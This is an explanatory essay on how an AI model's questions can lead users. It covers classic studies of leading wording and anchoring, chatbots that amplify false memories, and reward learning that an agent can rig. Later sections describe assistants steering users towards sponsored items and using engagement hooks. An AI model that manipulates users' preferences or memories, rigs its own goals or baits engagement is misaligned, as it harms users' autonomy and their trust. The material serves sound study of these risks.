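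Questions can also fail to prompt new thought if they raise something the person has already considered. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a system that recommends treatments for back pain and adds questions such as whether the patient's age is relevant. Most of the questions covered things the doctors already took into account or thought unimportant, and the doctors generally expected the questions not to help them reflect much. But they thought the questions could be useful reminders at the end of a long day or help less experienced colleagues. These were early interviews about a prototype, so they don't show whether the questions would have improved the doctors' decisions.

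A question that prompts reasoning can also steer it. The question about video games strongly implies that the argument is flawed, which helped because the AI was right. If the AI had mistaken a sound argument for a flawed one, the same kind of question might have led people to abandon a correct judgement and think they had worked out the answer for themselves.

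## How can a question change the preference it asks about?

Suppose an assistant asks three people who need a flight to London, "Most travellers prefer the morning flight. Shall I book that one?" All three say yes. The first works until four and wants the evening flight, but she is in a hurry and assumes it has sold out. The second hadn't thought about the time of day, and the remark about other travellers makes him want the morning flight. The third had planned to fly in the evening until the question changed her mind.

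The first user has misreported a settled preference, the second has formed a preference while answering (preference construction), and the third has changed one she already had. All three give the assistant the same answer and it books them the same flight, but only the first user doesn't want it.

People can reasonably form a preference while answering a question, since they can't have settled views on everything an assistant might ask. Li and colleagues found that a model's questions raised considerations that users hadn't anticipated. Forming a preference this way becomes a problem when something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, determines what the person prefers.

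To show misreporting, a researcher has to find out what the person wants without using the leading question, then check that they still want it afterwards. To show construction, the researcher needs evidence that the person had no settled preference before the question. Showing that a preference changed requires evidence of a stable preference beforehand and a different one afterwards, plus a comparison group, because some people would have changed their minds anyway. The table shows the pattern to look for in each case when a user says "morning".

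| What happened | Neutral questions beforehand | Leading question | Neutral question a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreported a preference | Evening each time | Morning | Evening |
| Formed a preference | No consistent answer | Morning | Morning |
| Changed a preference | Evening each time | Morning | Morning |

Real answers would be messier than this. The neutral questions might give people a preference, so some participants should skip them, and a preference formed on the spot might not last a week. Most of the classic experiments also lack the data in the first column. They compare groups who got different questions, which shows that the difference mattered but usually not which of the three effects caused it.

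### A word that takes something for granted

An assistant that asks "How early would you like to leave?" assumes that the user wants to leave early. A user who would rather leave at six in the evening has to correct the assistant before answering.

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into each other" estimated 40.8 mph on average, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The real speed mattered much less. Four of the films showed staged crashes, and the average estimate for the one at 20 mph (37.7) was about the same as for the two at 40 mph (39.7 and 36.1).

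A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 mph might pick 40 after reading "smashed". The verb might have affected only the answer, or it might also have altered the student's memory of the crash. To test for a change in memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit" and six of the 50 who had answered no question about speed.

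The verb also affected answers about glass among students who had given similar speeds. Of those who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer propose that what people see and what they hear about it later merge into a single memory. But some students may have remembered the word "smashed" and inferred that there must have been glass, and 34 of the 50 students who had read that word correctly said there was none.

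These students were reporting facts, so the experiment is not direct evidence about preferences, but a similar method could be used to study them. A week after asking a user a leading question about the morning flight, a researcher could ask about something the question never mentioned, such as which train the user would take on a similar trip. A user who had said "morning" only to finish the conversation would have no reason to choose the early train.

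### A price that people make up on the spot

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could affect what people are willing to pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number ($25 for a number ending in 25). They then stated the most they would pay for it. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because a random draw could commit them to buying one of the products on the terms they had accepted.

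Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Each fifth contained only about eleven people, so these averages are rough, but higher numbers went with significantly higher offers for all six products. The order of the offers was much more stable, with more than 95% of the students valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

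Ariely and colleagues think people have a range of acceptable prices in mind instead of a single price. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She agrees to $25 for the ordinary bottle, for no strong reason. From then on, the rare bottle has to be worth more than $25 to her. Her answers are consistent, so anyone who saw only them would think she had known all along what the wines were worth to her.

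The students could have taken the first number as a hint about the products' value, although they knew where it came from. In a second experiment, a lack of information is a less likely explanation, because participants had already heard the sound they were asked to price. At MIT, 132 participants listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound. One group then said whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, another group answered the same question about 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. All of them then stated the smallest real payments they would accept for listening to more of the sound. The average was 59.6 cents after the 50-cent question, 39.8 cents after the 10-cent question and 43.9 cents with no question.

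An assistant could do something similar by accident. If it asks "Would £250 a night be all right?" and then "What's your maximum?", it may get a higher figure than if it had asked only for the maximum. The user will probably then choose hotels that fit the figure, but this consistency doesn't prove that they had a budget in mind before the conversation.

### Two fair questions with opposite answers

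The students' prices moved while the order of their preferences held steady, but the order can also depend on the kind of question. Asking people which option they prefer can produce the opposite order from asking what they would pay for each, even when both questions are worded fairly. Asking for a preference may therefore not be safer for an assistant than asking for a price.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal expected values. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was riskier but had a larger prize, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at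 a time and stated the lowest price they would accept to sell each one.

People who know how much they like each bet should set a higher price on the one they chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Choosing the riskier bet and then setting a higher price on the safer one was rare, and 144 students never did it. Students reported preferences just as strong when their choices and prices conflicted as when they were consistent, so indifference doesn't seem to be the reason.

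In a smaller version, 14 students played the bets for money. They made each choice and set each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the final round. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still priced the risky one higher about 56% of the time. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student has chosen the same safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. When the interviewer asks whether he is satisfied with his bids and choices, he says yes.

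The 1971 paper's explanation is that people approach the two questions differently. Someone who sets a price starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, so a large prize strongly influences the price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the odds.

A user might favour a plain hotel near the station when asked "Which hotel would you rather stay in?" and a grand one with a view when asked "How much would you pay for each hotel?" If the user has no single ranking of the hotels, neither answer is a misreport. An assistant can therefore influence the answer by choosing which kind of question to ask, even if it removes every leading word.

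### What happens after the answer

Morwitz and colleagues (1993) found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it later. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product.

Misreporting can't explain the extra purchases, because an inaccurate answer wouldn't by itself make anyone buy more. The question may have formed or changed a preference, or it may just have reminded people of something they already wanted and would otherwise have delayed buying. Purchase data alone can't rule out the reminder explanation. Similarly, an assistant that asks "Are you thinking of adding travel insurance?" might sell some insurance without ever recommending it. If it repeated the question at every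 booking, it might put off the least interested users.

People can also defend a choice they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

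Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). The total was no more than 26% even when counting swaps they later said they had noticed. They noticed somewhat more often when they had more time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked very different.

Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some reasons applied only to the wrong photograph, such as praise for a woman's dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so they had retained some trace of it.

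The study by Johansson and colleagues suggests that a sincere and detailed reason is weak evidence that a person had the preference they are explaining. It measured what people noticed and said, so it doesn't show that anyone came to prefer the second face. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, a paper about investments and pensions, researchers have since extended these experiments beyond faces, and many people miss the swap even after researchers account for differences in attention and engagement.

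Suppose an assistant wrongly records that a user likes morning flights and asks her a month later, "Why do you prefer to fly in the morning?" She might reply that she likes to get the journey over with. Her answer would look like confirmation, and she might start to believe that she prefers morning flights, though the evidence from the photographs can't establish that last step.

### Defaults and buttons

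An assistant can also present a question as a set of buttons, and their design can favour one answer. Evidence about this comes from websites that ask visitors for permission to track them with cookies, small files stored in the visitor's browser.

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues tested three designs in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021). The first selected one answer in advance, the second coloured that answer's button blue, and the third hid the other answer behind a button labelled "Manage options". The 228 UK residents who took part thought they were rating the appearance of eight news websites. Each site opened with a consent request, and the eight requests covered every combination of the three designs.

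When the designs favoured tracking, none had a clear effect, because people accepted 93.8% of the requests anyway and only 4% of participants ever varied their answer. The researchers then reversed the designs to favour refusal and tested 255 more people, who accepted only 53.2% of the requests. Selecting "Do Not Agree" in advance doubled the odds of a refusal, and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by about two and a half, but the blue button still made no clear difference. If half of visitors would otherwise have refused, the first two designs would raise the refusal rate to about 67% and 71% respectively.

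Many of the extra refusals may not have been changes of mind. Some participants may just have clicked whatever was easiest, so the website recorded a preference they didn't have. When later asked which option they had picked, participants misremembered 2.6% of their decisions in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. Someone who had decided to refuse tracking would probably remember doing so. In about 40% of cases in both experiments, people said they hadn't read the request.

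Hiding an option also made participants feel slightly more in control of their data, so a user's feeling of control is poor evidence that a question was fair. But the websites were invented and the decision had no visible consequences, so people would probably pay more attention to a question about which flight to book.

### How an assistant's question can lead

Suppose an assistant asks, "Would you like the morning flight or the evening flight?" A user who would have preferred the train can say so only if she thinks of it. A closed list of options is quick to choose from and does no harm if it covers everything the user might want. If it doesn't, she can answer sincerely and still mislead the assistant about what she wants.

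Leaving out a cheap train that the assistant has found is worse, because the user has no way of knowing that the list is incomplete. Visitors to the news websites could still find the hidden option by clicking "Manage options". None of the classic experiments tested complete omission. Researchers could measure its effect simply by comparing the answers of people who saw different lists. Some difference would be legitimate, though, because people who learn of the train have a new option as well as a new question.

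Another common form puts the favoured option first and labels it, as in "1. Morning flight (recommended). 2. Evening flight." This has some of the same effect as a preselected answer, because the user can agree without thinking. But the recommendation may be based on something she should know before choosing, such as airlines cancelling fewer morning flights. She can't tell from the word "recommended" whether the reason is cancellations, her own past choices or something unrelated to her.

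A series of questions can lead the user even if each one is harmless. The assistant might ask, "Would you like time to settle in before dinner?" and then, "Would you rather not travel after dark?" The user says yes to both. When the assistant says, "Then I'll look at morning flights," she may feel she has already decided, although it never asked whether she has to work on Friday. Like the student who agreed to $25 for the ordinary wine, she will tend to give later answers that fit her earlier ones. A model can also narrow a conversation too early without favouring any answer, as Mixtral did with post-apocalyptic fiction.

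The question about what most travellers prefer is easy to rewrite:

| Version | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Leading | "Most travellers prefer the morning flight. Shall I book that one?" |
| Neutral | "Two flights on Friday have seats at the same price, one at 8:00 and one at 18:00. Which would you like, or would neither suit you?" |

The neutral version leaves out what other people want, describes both flights the same way, and makes the answers about equally easy to give. In the leading version, a user can get the morning flight with one word, but to get the evening flight she has to refuse the offer and ask what else there is. In the neutral version, the reply "neither" also lets her mention the train.

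The rewrite isn't perfectly neutral, because one flight has to come first. An assistant could vary the order between users so that the effect cancels out on average, but that wouldn't help the individual user. A user with no preference might also base her choice only on which time she read last.

### What leading wording costs

In the original flight example, the right flight was worth 10 and 70% of users wanted the morning one. Guessing the morning flight gave an average of 7, while asking gave 9 after subtracting 1 for the question.

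Now suppose the assistant asks the leading version, and half of the users who want the evening flight say "morning". Out of every 100 users, 15 get the wrong flight, so asking yields 8.5 − 1 = 7.5. That is still better than guessing, but three-quarters of the advantage has gone. If a share $s$ of the users who want the evening flight answer "morning", the average is

$$10(1 - 0.3s) - 1 = 9 - 3s$$

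At two-thirds, the result is 7, the same as if the assistant had guessed. If all of them say "morning", the result drops to 6, because everyone gets the flight a guess would have given them but also has to answer a question.

This calculation assumes that the users misreport a preference they still have. The result looks different if the question changes what they want.

| Question and its effect on users who want the evening flight | Users who say "morning" | Average result, by what users wanted before | Average result, by what users want afterwards |
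| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 70% | 9 | 9 |
| Leading question, half misreport | 85% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Leading question, half change their preference | 85% | 7.5 | 9 |

A satisfaction survey measures something close to the last column. It would probably detect the misreporting, because 15 users in 100 would have a flight they didn't want, and some would complain or switch to the evening flight. But if the question had changed their preferences, they would be as satisfied as everyone else, and a developer who compared the leading and neutral questions on satisfaction alone would find no loss.

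By comparing the answers, the developer could see that the wording had raised the share of users who said "morning" from 70% to 85%, but not whether the extra users had misreported a preference or changed one. If some of them had no preference before the question, there would be no earlier preference to judge the result against. The developer can't use the formula to decide which of the last two columns an assistant should try to raise, because it takes the user's preferences as given.

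### Evidence from chatbots

An early experiment on leading questions from chatbots was about memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), including Loftus, used the approach of the car-crash studies. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, then divided them into four groups. Three groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

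The first of these groups answered the questions in an online survey, and the second answered them in a chat that followed a fixed script. The third answered them in a chat with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If a participant answered yes to the question about the camera, the model told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. The fourth group went straight to the memory test. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants in each group accepted.

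| Group | Immediately | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that reinforced answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot didn't mislead people significantly more than the survey did, so there is no clear sign that a chat is more misleading than a form. The chatbot that reinforced people's answers misled them significantly more than either. Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference came from what the second one said after people answered. An assistant might do something similar if it responds to a hesitant "morning, I suppose" with "Great choice! You'll have the whole afternoon in London."

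The effect of the reinforcing chatbot was still present after a week, but the gap between its users and the comparison group, who saw no misleading questions, had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the comparison group was making more mistakes. The chatbot's users were also still more confident in their false memories than the comparison group was.

Chan and colleagues designed the chatbot to reinforce mistakes, so their figures don't show how often an ordinary assistant does this. The experiment also used language models from 2024, which are now several generations old. People who had used chatbots less were more susceptible, so the effect might be weaker now that more people are used to chatbots. But people who were more familiar with AI technology in general were also more susceptible, and the experiment doesn't show why.

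The researchers could also check every answer against the video. They knew that the robbers had no car, so they could count false memories of one. Preferences can't be checked this way, because the only record of what a person wanted is usually something they said or did, often in response to another question.

Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran the experiments with assistants that come closest to testing effects on preferences, but neither team recorded what each person wanted, then asked a leading question, then asked again in neutral terms. It is therefore unclear how strongly an assistant's wording affects real preferences, whether small effects build up over months of use, and how well people with settled views resist.

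The older experiments give conflicting hints about whether experience weakens this influence. In Morwitz and colleagues' study, experience with a product weakened the effects of being asked about it. Ariely and colleagues found that hearing the unpleasant sound repeatedly didn't weaken the influence of the first price. But the two studies measured different things, and a few minutes of hearing a noise may not be comparable to years of owning a car.

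Researchers could fill much of the gap by studying people planning a real trip. They could ask each person twice, a few days apart, when they would like to travel, and then have an assistant ask either the leading or the neutral question before it books a flight. A week later, they could ask again and offer a free change of flight. Users who had misreported their preferences would tend to switch back, while users whose preferences had changed would keep the booking. Researchers would have to compare the share who kept it with the share who changed their minds after the neutral question.

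## Why might an AI system come to ask leading questions?

An assistant might ask leading questions because it learned the wording from ordinary text, because training rewarded the answers such questions get, or because the company that runs it earns more from one answer than from another. Suppose a user in Edinburgh asks an agent to get them to London, and it replies, "Most people fly. Shall I look at flights?" Any of the three causes could produce this reply. The agent may have picked up the phrase from travel websites, where it is common. Steering people towards flights may have led to happier users in training, because the agent books flights more reliably than trains. Or an airline may pay the company a commission.

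These causes may favour different answers. Copied wording would favour whichever answer is common in the source text, even if nobody gains from it. Reward would favour the answer that most often ends in approval, and a business interest would favour the most profitable one. If a rail company paid the commission and the agent still suggested flights, the commission would be a poor explanation for the suggestion.

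The simplest explanation is that an AI system picks up leading questions by accident. Language models learn to write from human text, which is full of options marked "recommended" and questions like "How early would you like to leave?" A model could copy these habits without any feedback on their effects. If a copied phrase then happens to raise approval, training that rewards approval will make it more common.

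### How reward can favour a leading question

Suppose 100 people ask the agent to book a trip to London. It books flights successfully 90% of the time, but its tool for booking trains works only half the time. Forty of them want to fly and sixty want to take the train, and each is satisfied if they get the kind of ticket they wanted.

If the agent asks a neutral question, it satisfies 36 of the people who want to fly and 30 of those who want the train, or 66 in total. If it asks the leading question and half of the train group come to want a flight, 70 people want to fly and 30 want the train. The agent then satisfies 63 of those who want to fly and 15 of those who want the train, or 78 in total. But 27 of those 78 originally wanted the train and got a plane ticket, so the agent has given only 51 people what they originally wanted.

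| Question | Users who want to fly when the agent books | Satisfied at the end | Served by their original wishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 40 | 66 | 66 |
| Leading | 70 | 78 | 51 |

If a share $s$ of the train group changes its mind, the agent satisfies $66 + 24s$ users but gives only $66 - 30s$ what they originally wanted, so each extra person it persuades raises the first number and lowers the second. The developer could also reach 78 satisfied users with the neutral question by raising the success rate for trains from 50% to 70%, but that would take engineering work that changing the wording doesn't require.

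If training scores the agent on how satisfied users are at the end of each conversation, wordings that lead to more satisfied users will become more common. The agent can end up promoting flights even if nobody decided that it should and it doesn't intend to.

If the thirty users said "flights, I suppose" but still wanted the train, only 51 users would be satisfied. Training on satisfaction would therefore tend to remove leading questions that produce false answers and keep the ones that change people's minds. An automatic grader that only checks whether the booking matches the user's last answer would do worse, because it would record 78 successes whether or not the thirty had changed their minds.

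Herlihy and colleagues suspect that AI systems guess instead of asking because their replies are rated one at a time. One remedy is to score whole conversations, so that a good question gets credit for the better result it leads to. But this would also reward leading questions for persuading users.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a general form of this problem. Its agent learns its reward function, the rule that scores how well it does, while already acting to get a high score. If the agent learns the rule by asking people, its choice of whom to ask, or what to ask them, can affect which rule it learns.

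They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it expects to learn. In symbols, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions, including questions), $h$ a complete history of what happens, and $R$ a possible reward function. The process is unriggable if the average

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy. A process is "uninfluenceable" if facts outside the agent's control settle the reward function, so that questions can only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes still leave room for influence.

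In the main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent they ask recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

| What the child knows about the parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The process is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both will give the same answer, equally likely to be either career | None | Uninfluenceable |
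| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Can decide the career when the parents disagree, but doesn't change the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

In the last case the child isn't learning anything. Choosing a parent means choosing a career, and the child will choose the mother because banking pays more.

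An assistant that takes the user's answer as its goal can influence that goal through how it words the question. In the London example, there is a 40% chance that the user will want to fly after a neutral question and a 70% chance after a leading one. Because the expected goal depends on which question the assistant asks, the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents by trial and error in a grid of twelve squares, where each step took 0.1 off the score. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent asked the mother before going to the money, although her answer was certain, and scored 9.5. Judged by her answer, going straight to the money would have scored 9.9, but banking officially became the agent's goal only once she had said so. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking and went for the money. This gave it a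 nominal score of 4.9, because each career counted for half until a parent answered. Judged by the answer either parent would have given, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

A riggable process can therefore lead an agent to ask needless questions or fail to ask necessary ones, as well as to ask leading ones. All three happen because an answer counts only if the agent obtains it.

The proposed remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the goal is riggable because the agent can write it itself. The agent can't rig the goal if it is instead told to maximise what that person would have written if nobody had switched it on. The London agent would have to estimate which trip the user would have chosen without its question, and aim for that. The remedy also limits flexibility,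 since Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

These agents had all the relevant probabilities and acted in a very small world. Most of an assistant's training also happens before it talks to a particular user, so any rigging would probably develop over many training conversations rather than being worked out in one.

### Scoring a preference that has changed

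The parents in that example never change their minds, and the child only chooses which of them to hear. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the AI can change the person. People in the model can be in different states of mind, and each state has its own reward function for judging what the AI does.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The first theory scores −100 by his original wishes, but each later one scores +100 by his new wishes. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen is ahead after three rounds, so it learns to convert him.

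One response is to score the AI against a different set of the user's wishes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find a drawback in each.

| Score the AI by | Main cost |
| --- | --- |
| What the person wants at each moment | Rewards changing people if their later approval makes up for early objections |
| What they want at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| What they wanted at the start | Can hold them to wishes they would have had good reason to drop |
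| What they would have come to want without the AI | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| What they want at each moment, with no influence on their wishes allowed | May rule out nearly everything except doing nothing |
| Their immediate reaction only | Makes the AI less capable and still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set of wishes chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
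| All the wishes they might have, acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | May again leave only inaction |

Scoring by people's original wishes can penalise an agent for a useful warning. In the London example this method seems right, because the neutral question scores 66 and the leading one 51. But suppose the agent had told users, "My train bookings fail about half the time," and thirty of them had switched to flights for that reason. The figures would still be 78 and 51, so the agent would score worse for giving the warning than for asking the neutral question. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. A different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right score.

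An AI that serves people's original wishes can still have a reason to influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he is unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles scoring by final wishes, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They suggest this could help explain why chatbots flatter people. The resemblance is loose, since they also describe the same training as scoring immediate reactions.

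Shorter training conversations would remove some of the incentive to ask leading questions. A leading question is rewarded only after the user has answered and the agent has booked, so a system trained to optimize only its next reply gains less from asking one. But longer-term results can also reveal harm, such as the trust lost after clickbait gets its click. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring training on longer-term results.

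### Steering through the order of the options

A company can also steer users who don't yet know much about the options, without changing their preferences. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models an assistant whose company earns different amounts from different items. The company knows what each item earns, but at first neither it nor the user knows how much the user would like each one. Each question divides the remaining items into groups. The user senses how good each group is on average and picks the best one, and the questions continue until one item is left.

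Here is an example with four restaurants.

| Restaurant | Value to the user | Value to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steakhouse | 0 | 10 |
| Bistro | 5 | 8 |
| Pizzeria | 2 | 5 |
| Fish restaurant | 9 | 1 |

If the assistant asks, "Would you like the bistro, or something else?", the user compares the bistro's value of 5 with an average of 3.7 for the other three and takes the bistro. She never learns that one of the others was worth 9. If the assistant starts with the steakhouse, she rejects it. She then compares the bistro's 5 with an average of 5.5 for the two places left, rejects it too, and ends up at the fish restaurant. Starting with the steakhouse, the company's most profitable option, therefore leaves the company worse off and the user better off.

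Banchio and colleagues prove that no series of questions can lead the user to an item worth less to her than the average of the whole set, which is 4 here, so the company can't sell her the steakhouse or the pizzeria. They also show that she never regrets an earlier answer, because each answer leads to options at least as good on average as the ones she turned down. This would make the steering hard to detect from her complaints.

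Since the company doesn't know her tastes, with any fixed order it may earn as little as a tiny fraction of what it would have earned if it had known them. The best policy is to choose the first recommendation at random, with higher odds for more profitable items. With $n$ items, this guarantees that the company earns, on average, at least $1/(n-1)$ of what it would earn if it knew her tastes. With the four restaurants above, the guarantee is about 43%, and the assistant never suggests the fish restaurant first.

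Randomness has an advantage in *Controlling the Conversation* because the paper assumes the company doesn't even know which tastes are common. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) studies a sender who does know the odds, and proves that a single well-chosen framing of a message then does at least as well as any random mixture. A company with records of millions of conversations is probably closer to this second case, so an assistant could be steering users even if its questions don't vary.

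The user's main protection is being able to leave. If she might go elsewhere, the company does best by giving every item some chance of appearing by name, and it gains nothing by hiding items. If she can't leave and doesn't know what is missing, the company can show her only the steakhouse. Real users are often between these two cases, because they can easily open another app but may not realise they have a reason to.

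Banchio and colleagues call their paper a theoretical exercise and note that a company's separate aim could be public-spirited, such as showing people a balanced range of sources. In an article for Bocconi, his university in Milan, Banchio asks more pointedly whether companies that make their money from advertising want to show us the best restaurant or the one that paid most, and whether companies that profit from engagement want to help us choose or keep us talking.

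### Can competition protect users?

A user who leaves one assistant may go to a rival with different biases. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show that under some conditions a user can do as well with several biased assistants as with one that fully shares her aims.

They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and each system values the patient's health but adds 3 points for its sponsor's drug. Averaged over the three systems, every drug gets 1 extra point, so the biases cancel and the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would. The general condition is that some weighted combination of the assistants' aims, $U_1$ to $U_k$, comes close to the user's own, $u$:

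$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i + c - u\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

The weights $w_i$ can't be negative, $c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. No individual assistant has to be close to the user.

When this holds, Collina and colleagues prove that competition can protect the user in three settings. In the first, she talks to every assistant and reasons perfectly. In the second, she makes some errors but reports her views honestly. In the third, she tries them all, then uses only the one that serves her best. Each proof applies at equilibrium, where no company could gain by changing only its own assistant.

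Collina and colleagues also tested the condition on ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion polls. In all three, a weighted mix of AI models matched the target better than the best single model did. But for the ethical judgements and film ratings, the researchers created the models by rewording the same instructions. Small errors from rewording may be more likely to cancel out than the commercial interests of real companies.

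In the drug example, the protection can fail if the best treatment is physiotherapy and no physiotherapist sponsors an AI, because every drug then has a 1-point advantage over physiotherapy. Commercial assistants might similarly disagree about which product to buy but all favour buying something.

The theory also takes the user's aims as fixed. Suppose people try two travel agents, one that asks the neutral question and one that asks the leading question, and keep the one that leaves them more satisfied. The agent that asks the leading question wins by 78 to 66. Competition for satisfied customers could then spread leading questions instead of removing them.

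### Simulated users who never change their minds

Developers often train and test question-asking on simulated users, because real conversations are slow and expensive to collect. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google, which trains a small model called Gemma to ask people about their taste in films. A language model first writes profiles of people's taste from their past ratings. A model larger than Gemma writes a question for each item in a profile, and the system then removes the items one by one until the profile is empty. Gemma learns to ask the questions that would fill the profile in again, starting with broad ones such as favourite genres.

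To test it, the researchers let Gemma ask a second model up to ten questions, which the second model answered from the complete profile. Gemma's task was to recover that profile. Training raised its score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

This test can't detect a changed preference. A person who has never thought about animated musicals might start to like the idea when an assistant mentions them, but the test records "No Preference" for any subject the profile doesn't cover. *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for agents, also uses a fixed list of preferences for the agent to uncover.

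Fixed profiles offer one protection. If the sixty simulated users who want the train can't be persuaded, a leading question earns no more reward than a neutral one, so training neither favours nor discourages it. But leading questions can still enter the training data. In Google's method, the model that writes the training questions is given the answers, so a profile that lists action films can produce the question "Do you like action movies?" This is harmless when the answer comes from a fixed profile, but it might lead an undecided person towards yes. If an assistant learned this habit, it would be an unintended result of how the researchers made the data.

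### What deployed systems do

The reward explanation is still mostly theoretical. None of the work above shows an assistant that learned to ask leading questions because they made users easier to satisfy. There is better evidence that assistants can steer people when someone tells them to.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used search chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, little more than the 20% expected by chance. People who used the chatbot chose one 61.2% of the time, and most participants didn't notice any promotion. An earlier paper, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer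 Behavior Without Detection* (2024), tested this kind of steering with a choice between two products.

These experiments show what a company could do if it wanted to. They measured the effect of whole conversations, so they don't show how much the questions contributed. There is little evidence from ordinary use. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 real conversations about purchases and labelled only one as redirecting the user to a named option. In 49 of the 67, the user never wrote again about the purchase, so there is no record of what the advice led to.

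Questions that prolong a conversation are easier to find. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, uses the term "engagement hook" for cases where an assistant holds back something it could have said at once, or leaves a subject open to give the user a reason to return. An example is "Would you like to know the one mistake most people make?" This question passes the same-next-step test for stalling, because a yes and a no lead to different replies, but the user has to ask again for something the assistant could have included in its answer.

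Many ChatGPT users complained about such endings in early 2026. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes losing half an hour reading about celebrities who have had heart valve surgery after the chatbot hinted that there were "quite a few". OpenAI promised fewer such endings in its release notes that March, according to a Particle.news report on the update to the GPT-5.3 Instant model.

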